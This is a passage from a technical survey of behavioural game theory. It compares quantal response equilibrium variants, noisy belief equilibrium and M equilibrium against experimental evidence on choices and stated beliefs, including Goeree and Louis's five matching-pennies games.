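The cancellation holds for any belief, true or false. Each type's logit response to a given belief is therefore the same in every game, as are the equilibria of QRE, HQRE, TQRE and every other form of SQRE. Nash equilibrium, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy also predict no change, because a best response depends on the same differences in expected payoff. The design can therefore test all these models without estimating any parameters.

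### The five findings

Goeree and Louis report five results:

1. Choices differ across the games.
2. Beliefs differ across the games.
3. Beliefs are incorrect in every game.
4. Choices vary across people in the same role.
5. Beliefs vary across people in the same role.

For the first two, they compared every pair of games, testing Row's and Column's averages together. Each p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

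| Games compared | Choices | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.14 | 0.049 |
| 2 and 4 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 3 and 4 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 3 and 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |

Choices differ significantly in seven of the ten pairs of games, and beliefs in eight. With ten comparisons, one or two p-values near 0.05 could occur by chance, but the smallest are far too low for that. Games 1 and 5 are the only pair with no significant difference in either choices or beliefs, so adding 40 points to every payoff seems to matter less than adding them to only some.

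For the third finding, Goeree and Louis compared average beliefs with average choices and found that they differed significantly in all five games, with p-values close to zero. For the fourth, they asked how much the frequency of playing A would vary across people if everyone in a role had the same probability of playing it in each of the eight rounds. The actual variation was significantly larger in both roles in every game except game 2, where it was significantly larger for Row (p = 0.03) but not for Column (p = 0.12). Reported beliefs also varied significantly across people in both roles and all five games.

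Subjects chose the best response to their stated belief 65 per cent of the time. Depending on the game, the rate was 55 to 61 per cent for Row players and 66 to 75 per cent for Column players. Quantal response predicts this gap, because Column players can lose up to 50 points from a wrong choice and Row players at most 10. In the QRE with λ = 0.1, Row players would choose their best response 63 per cent of the time and Column players 77 per cent, close to the observed 61 and 75 per cent in game 1.

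### The findings against the models

The next table sets each finding against the three models, following the published 2021 version of the paper.

| Finding | QRE | HQRE | SQRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices differ across games | No | No | No |
| Beliefs differ across games | No | No | No |
| Beliefs are incorrect | No | No | Yes |
| Choices vary across people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs vary across people | No | No | Yes |

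HQRE fails on the third and fifth findings because, unlike SQRE, it requires everyone in a role to hold the same correct belief. In their 2018 draft, Goeree and Louis credited SQRE with explaining only incorrect beliefs and varied choices. They added varied beliefs to that list in the later version, as the definition of SQRE requires.

A "yes" in this table is weak support for SQRE, because it only means that some distribution of λ and some set of beliefs could produce the finding. Nobody has fitted SQRE to these reports, but Goeree and Louis have published their data, so it could be tested. One could estimate each subject's λ from how closely their choices followed their stated beliefs, without solving for an equilibrium. SQRE implies that people with the same role and the same λ hold the same belief, so one could then check whether λ predicts the reports.

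Despite its "no" entries, HQRE can fit each of the five games separately, because average choices in every game lie in the region it permits. The evidence against it comes from comparing the games and from the belief reports.

### How accurate the reports are

HQRE fails on the third and fifth findings only if subjects reported their beliefs exactly. The payment scheme gave them only a small incentive to be truthful.

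After a subject placed the slider, the computer drew two random points on it. The subject won a prize of 60 points unless both random points were closer to the opponent's actual choice. Suppose a subject believes that the opponent will play A with probability b but reports r. If the opponent plays A, each random point is closer with probability 1 − r, so the subject loses with probability (1 − r)². If the opponent plays B, the subject loses with probability r². The overall chance of losing is

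b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = b. So players do best to report truthfully, even if they dislike risk. But a report 10 percentage points away from b reduces the chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, which costs the player 0.6 points on average, or about a quarter of a euro cent.

A quantal response player would be careless about a mistake that lowers their payoff so little. If a Row player with λ = 0.1 held the correct QRE belief of 0.23 and applied the logit rule to the slider as well as to the game, their reports would average 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The average is too high because there is more room for error above 0.23 than below it. If λ differed across people, those with a low λ would give reports closer to 0.5 on average than those with a high λ. HQRE with noisy reports could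 therefore produce both incorrect average reports and lasting differences between people, even if everyone held the same correct belief.

This noise cannot explain the second finding, because adding constants to the game leaves the slider task unchanged. It also pulls average reports towards one half, so it could not be the whole explanation if average reports were more extreme than actual choices.

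Asking for beliefs may also change how people play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, a 2025 paper on how to pay for reports without influencing other decisions, cites an experiment in which Rutström and Wilcox compared paid and unpaid reports in a repeated game. Payment affected play, perhaps more by changing how people thought than by changing their incentives. Goeree and Louis's subjects reported beliefs in every game, so this effect does not explain the differences between games. But people who are not asked for beliefs may think less about their opponents.

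### Responses that depend on more than payoff differences

SQRE's failure on the first two findings depends on the assumption that people use the logit rule. The rest of the definition does not require that rule, so one could replace it and keep the types and subjective beliefs. Replacing logit with probit would not help, because any rule that adds private disturbances to payoffs, with a distribution that does not depend on the payoffs, uses only payoff differences.

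Under the Luce rule, which Goeree and Louis use to solve an example in their 2018 draft, the probability of an action is proportional to a power of its expected payoff. Ratios of payoffs matter instead of differences, so adding the same constant to every payoff changes the predicted behaviour. For example, adding 40 points to payoffs of 20 and 10 makes them 60 and 50, which turns a large advantage into a small one.

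The table gives equilibrium probabilities for the Luce rule with an exponent of 2, and for two alternatives that keep the logit rule but change what players care about. All players in these examples are equally rational and have correct beliefs. Each cell gives Row's probability of A, then Column's.

| Game | Logit, own points | Luce rule | Logit, risk aversion | Logit, concern for the other player |
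|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.39, 0.23 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.35, 0.34 |

The Luce rule predicts that the games will differ, but it gets the pattern wrong. It predicts a large difference between games 1 and 5, where subjects' choices and beliefs differed least clearly, and almost none between games 4 and 5, where both differed significantly. Adding subjective beliefs would give the model more freedom to fit this pattern, but the better fit would then come from the beliefs rather than the Luce rule.

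The Luce rule responds to ratios of payoffs, so it needs a natural zero. It is unclear whether subjects count zero as earning no points in this round, earning no points today, or receiving only the 5 euros paid for turning up. If a researcher can choose the zero after seeing the data, and choose a different response rule for each experiment, the model rules out much less than the logit version does.

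### Players who care about more than their own points

The payoffs in the logit rule need not be points. A risk-averse person values each additional point less than the one before, so adding 40 points to an outcome reduces the value of further gains there, and the extra 40 points no longer cancel. Goeree and Louis say risk aversion could matter in some games.

The risk-averse column in the table assumes that people value an outcome by the square root of its points, with λ = 1 per unit of that value. In game 1, winning 20 points instead of 10 is worth 1.31 units to Row. In game 5, winning 60 instead of 50 is worth only 0.67 units, so Row responds less to Column's behaviour and plays A more often. The predicted changes are moderate. Game 3 stands out because Column plays A most often there.

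But risk aversion is an awkward explanation at such small stakes. Ten points are worth 4 euro cents. For the example to work, people must value an extra 4 cents about half as much when they already have 20 cents from the round as when they have only 4. Someone who thought about their total earnings for the day, or their savings, would value the extra 4 cents almost the same in both cases.

Concern for the other player's payoff is more promising. In Charness and Rabin's model, people put some weight on the other person's payoff, and the weight depends on who is ahead. For some of their three-action games, Goeree and Louis used a weight of one third for a player who is ahead, which makes that player somewhat generous, and minus one seventh for a player who is behind, which makes that player slightly envious.

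With these weights and λ = 0.1, the model predicts identical behaviour in games 1 and 5, because adding 40 to every payoff does not change who is ahead or by how much. It also predicts that game 4 will differ most from the others. Goeree and Louis describe game 4 as the most different in subjects' choices, and they found the least evidence of a difference between games 1 and 5. But the model has Column playing A more than half the time in game 4, which did not happen, and it predicts only a small difference between games 2 and 5, where choices differed significantly (p = 0.005). The weights come from other games, so a proper estimate might do better or worse.

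If players care about each other's payoffs, HQRE could explain why choices and beliefs change across games as well as why choices vary across people. It still could not explain incorrect or varied beliefs unless the reports were noisy. SQRE could in principle accommodate all five findings. Adding preferences such as risk aversion or generosity weakens the test only slightly if the researcher measures them in a separate task and uses the results to predict behaviour in the games. If the researcher instead chooses the values of all the outcomes freely, the five games need no longer have anything in common, and they no longer test the models.

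### Rationality or beliefs that change from game to game

The prediction of no change also assumes that the distribution of λ, and what people believe about it, stay fixed. That assumption may not hold, because the λ that Rogers and colleagues estimated varied widely between games, even though the subjects were the same.

*Homogeneity Bias* argues that the λ fitted to a mixed population depends on payoff differences, but these are the same in all five games, so that explanation does not apply here. A real change in λ would need another cause, such as attention. Larger payoffs might make people concentrate more, but then games 1 and 5 should differ clearly.

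People might instead judge differences relative to the range of payoffs they see. A difference of 10 points looks large when all payoffs lie between 10 and 20, and small when they run from 10 to 60. Row's payoffs span 10 points in games 1 and 5 and 50 points in the other three. Column's span 90 points in game 3 and 50 in the rest. If λ depends only on this range, games 1 and 5 should look alike, as should games 2 and 4, and all other pairs should differ. The belief reports fit this prediction, since only those two pairs show no significant difference. But choices differ strongly between games 2 and 4, which the prediction does not allow. The pattern in beliefs may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to test with new games.

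SQRE can also keep λ fixed and vary only what people believe about it. This alone can change both their choices and their stated beliefs, as in the earlier example where people overestimated the share of random players. But SQRE doesn't explain why 40 extra points should make opponents seem more random.

If beliefs or λ can change freely, the models lose most of their testable predictions. The five games provide ten average choice frequencies, one for each role in each game. A separate λ for each role in each game gives ten parameters, which can fit all ten frequencies exactly as long as the frequencies lie in the permitted region. SQRE would be even more flexible, because its beliefs could change as well.

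Small groups can also differ by chance. In the two-type HQRE, the average frequency of A among eight Column players over eight rounds has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 6 if all 64 choices were independent draws with the same probability. Because people differ, a test that treats every choice as independent exaggerates the evidence that two groups behave differently. This exaggeration matters more for the p-values near 0.05 than for those below 0.001.

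SQRE could also explain a difference between the two games by a switch between equilibria. Adding constants leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but the earlier example with circular beliefs had three equilibria in this same game. Players could be in one equilibrium in game 1 and another in game 2 without any change in λ or in their beliefs about it. HQRE can't explain a difference this way because it has only one equilibrium here. The SQRE explanation would need a reason why extra points lead people to a different equilibrium. Without one, it could fit almost any difference after the fact.

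### Beliefs in thirteen other games

Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, found incorrect beliefs in a wider range of games than these five, which are closely related and could be unusual. Their 141 subjects reported beliefs in ten two-player games and three three-player games, with three actions for each player. Most games lasted 15 rounds, and the payment scheme was similar. They rejected the hypothesis that average beliefs matched average choices in all 13 games, with a p-value of 0.02 in one and below 0.01 in the rest.

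In every game, subjects underestimated how often others would choose the most common action and overestimated how often they would choose the least common one. On average, subjects chose the most common action 74 per cent of the time but expected others to choose it 56 per cent of the time. This pattern would arise if subjects thought others' choices were more random than they are, as in TQRE and in Weizsäcker's estimates, but noisy reports of beliefs would also produce it.

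Results from two of the games suggest that a fixed amount of noise does not fully explain the stated beliefs. Subjects chose the most common action almost equally often in both games, 88 and 89 per cent of the time, but they expected it 52 per cent of the time in one game and 70 per cent in the other. If beliefs were the true frequencies mixed with extra random players, those players would have to make up about two thirds of the imagined population in the first game and one third in the second. An SQRE in which people always overestimate the share of random players by the same amount has the same problem. Different groups played the two games, so some of the gap may reflect differences between people.

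Despite these errors, the reported belief implied the same best action as the opponents' actual choices in 78 per cent of reports. Assuming correct beliefs therefore does less damage to a model of best responses than to a logit model, in which choices also depend on how much better one action seems than another.

Subjects' choices broadly followed their stated beliefs. They chose the best action given their belief 64 per cent of the time, the second best 26 per cent and the worst 11 per cent. In one three-player game, however, they chose the worst action 43 per cent of the time and the best only 37 per cent. No logit player, whatever their λ, would choose the worst action more often than the best given the belief they reported. Either the reports differed from the beliefs that guided choices, or subjects cared about something other than their expected points.

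Another game exposes a limit of SQRE itself. The table shows a player's own payoffs, with the actions relabelled A, B and C.

| Player's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C | Actual frequency | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

Goeree and García-Pola show that QRE cannot make B the most common action, and they conclude that one has to give up correct beliefs. Giving them up in the way SQRE does is not enough, however:

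1. B never pays less than A, so every type chooses B at least as often as A.
2. Players in an SQRE know how each type behaves, so they all expect B at least as often as A. Against such an opponent, C pays at least as much as A on average. Every type therefore chooses C at least as often as A.
3. Players know this too, so they all expect C at least as often as A. The advantage of C over B is 20 points times the probability of C minus the probability of A, which cannot be negative. Every type therefore chooses C at least as often as B.

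In any SQRE, then, players choose C at least as often as B, whatever the distribution of λ and whatever they believe about it. But subjects chose B almost fifteen times as often as C. The argument requires only that every type choose better-paying actions at least as often as worse ones, so it does not depend on the logit formula.

On average, subjects reported expecting A slightly more often than C, so as a group they had not reached the conclusion of the second step. They seem to have been wrong about what a careful opponent would do. SQRE lets players be wrong about how many careful opponents they face, but it does not allow this other mistake, which may be where the model goes wrong.

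A single average probability usually cannot distinguish these two mistakes. A person who expects A 40 per cent of the time may imagine opponents who all play it 40 per cent of the time, or a mixture of random players and players who rarely choose it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), subjects in a number-guessing game reported their beliefs in more detail by distributing 17 tokens, one for each other participant in the session, across 20 ranges of possible guesses. This can show whether someone expects one group of players or several distinct ones. In a game with two actions, an experimenter could get similar information by asking how many opponents will play A in none of the eight rounds, in one of them, and so on.

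## What no choice of parameters or beliefs can explain

SQRE can fit any pair of average frequencies (p, q) in the running game, while HQRE can fit only a sixth of them. In the earlier chain of point beliefs, the Row player with λ = 0.2 chooses A with probability 0.127, and the Column players with λ = 0.2 and λ = 1 choose it with probabilities 0.018 and 0.915. If we add a Row player with λ = 1 who is certain of facing the Column player with λ = 1, that player almost always chooses A. Strategies in an SQRE do not depend on the true mix of types, so a researcher can give these four types any shares. Row's average can then be anything from 0.127 to nearly 1, and Column's anything from 0.018 to 0.915, which covers 78 per cent of all pairs. Chains with larger values of λ cover the rest.

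This happens because each action in matching pennies is the best response to some action by the opponent, so some chain of beliefs leads a player to choose it. In games without that property, SQRE rules out much behavior.

### Expecting an opponent to choose a bad action

Players in an SQRE know how each type behaves, so they must expect an opponent to play some average of how these types play. This restricts beliefs most clearly when an action is dominated, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Goeree and Louis give a simple example, with Row's payoff listed first.

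| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

D always gives Row a higher payoff than U, so every Row type chooses U at most half the time. Any average across these types is also at most one half, so no Column player can expect U with a probability above one half. Likewise, no Row player can expect L with a probability above one half.

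These limits on beliefs also narrow the range of possible choices. If Column expects U with probability q, R seems better than L by 3 − 2q points. With no restriction on q, a Column player with λ = 1 could choose L anywhere from 5 to 27 per cent of the time. Since q cannot exceed one half, the upper limit falls to 12 per cent.

An experimenter could test this with belief reports alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is dominated, so a subject who expects 60 per cent of others to cooperate cannot be in an SQRE, provided that everyone cares only about their own points. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that belief reports depend on an uninformative default created by the elicitation method. But a default of 50 per cent would only pull reports towards one half, so it could not turn a belief below one half into a report above it.

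### An action that at most a third of people choose

Logit responses impose a stricter limit in another of Goeree and Louis's examples, where both players have the same three actions. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

| Player's action | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Even mix of B and Y | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

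Neither B nor Y alone dominates R, but tossing a coin between them always pays more than R. It follows that no type chooses R more than a third of the time. Let x be λ times the amount by which B seems better than R, and y be λ times the amount by which Y seems better than R. Either can be negative. The logit rule gives

Pr(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(x) + exp(y)).

The average of x and y is λ times the advantage of the even mix over R, so it is never negative. Also,

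exp(x) + exp(y) − 2exp((x + y)/2) = (exp(x/2) − exp(y/2))² ≥ 0.

The sum exp(x) + exp(y) is therefore at least 2exp((x + y)/2), which is at least 2, and so Pr(R) is at most 1/3.

The proof holds for any λ and any beliefs, so the limit applies to every type and to every average of types. It also applies to what players expect of each other, so the probability r with which a player expects R is at most 1/3. To that player, Y seems better than R by 3 − 9r points. This difference is never negative, so every type chooses Y at least as often as R.

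These limits depend on the logit formula. Suppose instead that people choose their best action 50 per cent of the time, the second best 40 per cent and the worst 10 per cent. If everyone expects B 50 per cent of the time and R 40 per cent, B is worth 8 points, R 3.6 and Y 3. R is second best, so people choose it 40 per cent of the time, as everyone expected.

### The "no logit" experiment

Goeree and Louis ran an experiment on a related game they called "no logit". Subjects played it for 15 rounds and reported their beliefs as in the five two-action games. The table again shows a player's own payoffs.

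| Player's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 61 | 30 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose C. No logit QRE has B as the most common action, A second and C last. Goeree and Louis sorted the reported beliefs into clusters, averaged the choices in each cluster, and found that 62 per cent of choices belonged to the region that logit QRE cannot reach.

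SQRE cannot reach the region either, but showing this takes a different argument. The one-third limit does not apply to this game, because against an opponent who plays B, an even mix of B and C yields 50.5, less than the 60 from A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities a player assigns to the opponent choosing A, B and C.

1. A seems better than C by 20a − b − 20c points, and B seems better than A by 430a − 20b − 10c. The second difference is always at least 21.5 times the first.
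2. If a type thinks A is better than C, its log odds of B over A are therefore at least 21.5 times its log odds of A over C. Such a type chooses A only slightly more often than C. The gap is at most 1.7 per cent of the probability of B.
3. To think that A is better than C, a player must expect a gap of more than 5 per cent of the probability of B. No type behaves like this, and neither does any mixture of types, so no player in an SQRE can expect it.

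Every type therefore thinks C is better than A and chooses it at least as often. This should hold in each cluster of beliefs as well as overall, so the 62 per cent counts against SQRE as much as against QRE.

The proof assumes that players care only about their own points. If the opponent plays B, a player who chooses A instead of C gets 1 point less, but the opponent gets 500 points instead of none. B was common, so even slight generosity could have made A more popular than C. A version of the game with a smaller prize for the other player would help to test whether generosity explains the result.

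### Beliefs that change from round to round

SQRE also requires two people with the same role and the same λ to hold the same belief. This restriction is weak across people, because a researcher can let beliefs differ sharply between λ = 0.20 and λ = 0.21, and nobody can measure λ that precisely. The restriction is stronger within one person. If λ is a stable trait, someone who plays the same game again without learning anything new should hold the same belief.

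Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested whether people do. Their six games were versions of matching pennies that differed only in X, the prize player 1 received when player 1 chose "up" and player 2 chose "left". X ranged from 1 to 80. In the main treatment, 110 students at Columbia and Barnard first played 20 rounds, including each of the six games twice. They then played 40 more against the recorded choices of first-stage subjects and reported a belief before each choice. Each of the six games came up five times in this second stage, never twice within three rounds, and a subject's five reports on a game all concerned the same recorded choices. Subjects learned no results until the end.

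The highest and lowest of a subject's five reports differed by an average of 25 percentage points for player 1 and 21 for player 2. Learning does not explain this, since average beliefs showed no trend, and removing each subject's own trend still left gaps of 21 and 18 points. Beliefs varied even more between subjects than within one subject's reports, so the data also show the differences between people that SQRE was designed to describe.

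Changes in a subject's reports predicted that subject's choices. When player 2's report rose by 1 point relative to their own average for the game, the probability of the corresponding action changed by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. If the reports had varied only because subjects were careless with the numbers while their beliefs stayed fixed, they should not have predicted choices. The relationship held even for reports at least 30 points away from the belief at which player 2 would be indifferent, so subjects responded to the size of an action's advantage as well as to which action was better, as quantal response assumes.

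Friedman and Ward's argument requires that the number a subject typed did not itself influence the choice that followed. Someone who has just typed 70 may want to act consistently with it, which would link reports to choices even if the underlying belief had not changed. Asking for the choice first in some rounds would help check this.

SQRE could accommodate changing beliefs if λ changed from round to round. A player would then have to be equally careful whenever their λ was the same, and their beliefs and precision would have to change together. Nobody appears to have tested this. The alternative is to treat beliefs as random.

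### Models with noise in beliefs

Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proposes noisy belief equilibrium, which reverses the assumptions of QRE. Players always choose a best response, but to a belief drawn at random from a distribution that depends on what opponents do. Two conditions limit what the model can explain: the median belief about an action must equal the action's true frequency, and the whole distribution of beliefs must shift upwards when opponents choose that action more often.

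Sampling from memory produces beliefs roughly like this. Suppose each player in the running game recalls three randomly chosen past opponents and takes their choices as typical. Row plays A if at least two of the three played A. Column plays A only if none did, because even one in three is above the 1/6 at which Column is indifferent. The equilibrium conditions are

q = 3p² − 2p³

p = (1 − q)³.

The solution is q ≈ 0.291 and p ≈ 0.357. A Row player's belief varies between 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 from round to round, and players always choose the best action given their beliefs. Yet the average choices look like those of a QRE. Friedman proves that in any single matching pennies game of this kind, noisy belief equilibrium permits exactly the same average choices as QRE with regular responses. In the running game, both models permit one sixth of all pairs (p, q).

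The two models make different predictions when payoffs change. Doubling every payoff does not change which action is best against a given belief, so the noisy-belief model predicts no effect. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found only weak evidence of payoff-magnitude effects, which fits this prediction, but Friedman notes that other experimenters have found such effects in centipede and ultimatum games. Noisy beliefs also cannot explain why choices differed across Goeree and Louis's five games, because the added points leave the best action against a given belief unchanged, unless those points also change how people form beliefs.

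The basic model is also too strict in games with bad actions, because it allows only actions that survive repeated elimination of those that are never a best response. In the "no logit" game, only action C survives. Friedman therefore considers a version in which players sometimes choose completely at random.

Friedman and Ward used their data to compare noise in responses with noise in beliefs. They predicted each subject's choices first from a fixed belief with noisy responses, and then from the subject's varying belief reports with best responses. For player 1, both predictions missed the subject's actual choice frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For player 2, the errors were 13 points with noisy responses and 16 with noisy beliefs. Predicting that every subject chooses each action half the time gave errors of 36 points for player 1 and 41 for player 2. Four subjects in the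 role of player 2 almost always chose the worse action given their reported beliefs. When they were excluded, noisy beliefs predicted slightly better than noisy responses.

The condition that beliefs are right on average failed for player 2 in all six games. Subjects in that role expected player 1 to pursue the larger prize much more often than player 1 did. Player 1's beliefs about player 2 were close to the truth. SQRE can accommodate player 2's bias but not the variation in each person's beliefs. Noisy belief equilibrium can accommodate that variation, but it requires beliefs to be right on average.

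A model that combines noisy choices with noisy beliefs excludes much less than a model with only one of them. With X = 80, QRE and noisy belief equilibrium each permit 15 per cent of all pairs of average choices, while the combined model permits 51 per cent. Friedman and Ward point out that the combined model is easier to reject when players also report their beliefs, because each of its conditions concerns either how choices follow from beliefs or how beliefs follow from opponents' behaviour.

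### Whether data can contradict QRE

Economists had already debated how flexible QRE itself is. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can fit any behavior in any single game, even if the disturbances to a player's different actions must be independent, or must all have the same distribution. Imposing both restrictions together does rule out some behavior.

The earlier example of a rigged disturbance used independent draws with different distributions. The other case is more surprising because neither action seems to have an advantage. Suppose subjects in the running game choose A 90 per cent of the time in both roles. A λ of 0.27 would explain Row's behaviour, since A is better for Row by 8 points. But Column loses 44 points by playing A.

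Let Column's disturbance to B be uniform between −250 and 250. The disturbance to A is 50 points higher, unless that would take it above 250, in which case it wraps around to the bottom of the range by dropping 500 points. Both disturbances then have the same uniform distribution with mean zero. But 90 per cent of the time, the disturbance to A is 50 points higher than the disturbance to B, which outweighs the 44-point loss from choosing A, so Column chooses A. The other 10 per cent of the time, it is 450 points lower and Column chooses B. Changing the width of the range can produce any other frequency.

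Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the assumptions about disturbances exclude other outcomes. They do not conclude that QRE is wrong. The logit form excludes many outcomes because its equilibria lie on curves, but how many depends on the game. In one three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, each player has one plainly bad action. Once people avoid it, logit QRE allows almost any division between the other two, as long as the Nash action is at least as common as the other. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the range of possible equilibria before treating a good fit as evidence for a model.

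Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied by restricting the responses directly. A regular QRE can use any response rule that meets the four conditions listed earlier for Golman's representative agent. The most important condition is that better-paying actions are more likely, which the 90 per cent example violates. Regular QRE also predicts how play changes across games if the response rule stays fixed. For example, if Column's prize in the running game rises, Column must play B more often and Row must play A less often.

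Whether people always choose better actions more often has to be tested with data, and Goeree and colleagues show that this condition can fail for ordinary-looking disturbances. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and the disturbances are independent and normal, with a variance of 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the others. People then choose the worst action about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. This might happen if people disagreed widely about how appealing one option is and hardly at all about the others.

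Haile and colleagues consider comparisons across games the most promising test. These comparisons require some limit on how disturbances can change when payoffs change, since otherwise a researcher could choose new disturbances for each game. Melo and colleagues used this approach to reject QRE for their pooled data without assuming the logit rule.

SQRE as Rogers and colleagues define it keeps the logit rule, so it can't explain more data by using specially chosen disturbances. If it allowed any regular response instead, the limit of one half on dominated actions would still hold, because that limit requires only that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. The limit of one third on R would rise to one half.

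### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis's alternative, M equilibrium, drops both the response formula and the assumption of correct beliefs. Each player's choice probabilities must rank the actions in the same order as their expected payoffs given that player's beliefs. The expected payoffs calculated from those beliefs must also have the same ranking as those calculated from the opponents' true choice probabilities. Beliefs can be wrong and can differ between people, as long as the errors do not change the ranking.

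The prediction is a set of choices and a set of beliefs, with no parameters to estimate. In the running game, both players must choose B at least half the time, and B must actually be the better action for both. This again gives q between 1/6 and 1/2 and p between 0 and 1/2. Row can hold any belief about p up to 1/2, and Column can hold any belief about q from 1/6 to 1, because B remains the better action throughout these ranges. These beliefs cover five twelfths of all possible belief pairs.

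Average choices and beliefs fell inside these sets in all five of Goeree and Louis's games. M equilibrium thus accommodates differences between the games, as well as beliefs that are wrong and vary across people. But because the sets are identical in all five games, it does not predict that the games will differ, or in which direction. Unlike regular QRE with a fixed response rule, it also cannot predict that Column will play B more often when the prize for B rises, because a larger prize only lowers the minimum for q.

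Goeree and Louis respond to the objection that set-valued predictions are too permissive by showing that the sets shrink quickly as the number of actions grows. An M equilibrium fixes one ranking of actions for each player, so in a two-player game it covers at most 1/4 of all possible combinations of choice probabilities when each player has two actions, and at most 1/36 when each has three. However, a game can have several M equilibria, and together they permit essentially the same choices as regular QRE does across all regular response rules.

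The next table compares the models on three of the games in this section. It assumes that players care only about their own points.

| Model | Share of pairs (p, q) permitted in the running game | Upper limit on R in the three-action example | Can B be most common and A second in the "no logit" game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE, one λ | A curve | 1/3 | No |
| HQRE | 1/6 | 1/3 | No |
| SQRE | All | 1/3 | No |
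| Noisy belief equilibrium | 1/6 | 0 | No |
| Regular QRE | 1/6 | 1/2 | Yes |
| M equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/2 | Yes |

SQRE and M equilibrium each allow behaviour that the other rules out. In SQRE, people can be wrong about which action is better, as in the example where two Column players chose opposite actions, but their choices must follow a precise formula that turns payoffs into choices. M equilibrium does not use this formula, but everyone must rank the actions correctly.

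Having several M equilibria makes the theory harder to test. Goeree and Louis ran two versions of another three-action game, which differed only by constants added to the payoffs and each had four M equilibria. In one version, average choices and beliefs both fell in the sets of the same equilibrium. In the other, average choices fell outside every equilibrium's set. Goeree and Louis suggest that different people were playing different equilibria. When they grouped the data by reported belief, the choices in most groups were in or near the set that matched the beliefs. This explanation is reasonable, but mixtures of equilibria can produce many averages that no single equilibrium permits.

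Goeree later became critical of the concept. He and García-Pola object that its choice sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games, while its belief sets can be too small. In one of their games, the only permitted belief is that opponents choose all three actions equally often. They attribute this to the requirement that beliefs rank every action correctly, even though a player who wants the best action only needs to identify that one.

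M equilibrium also cannot explain the result in their game where 88 per cent of subjects chose B, for almost the same reason as SQRE. The earlier argument that C must be at least as common as B still holds if we replace players' beliefs about their opponents' choices with the opponents' actual choices.
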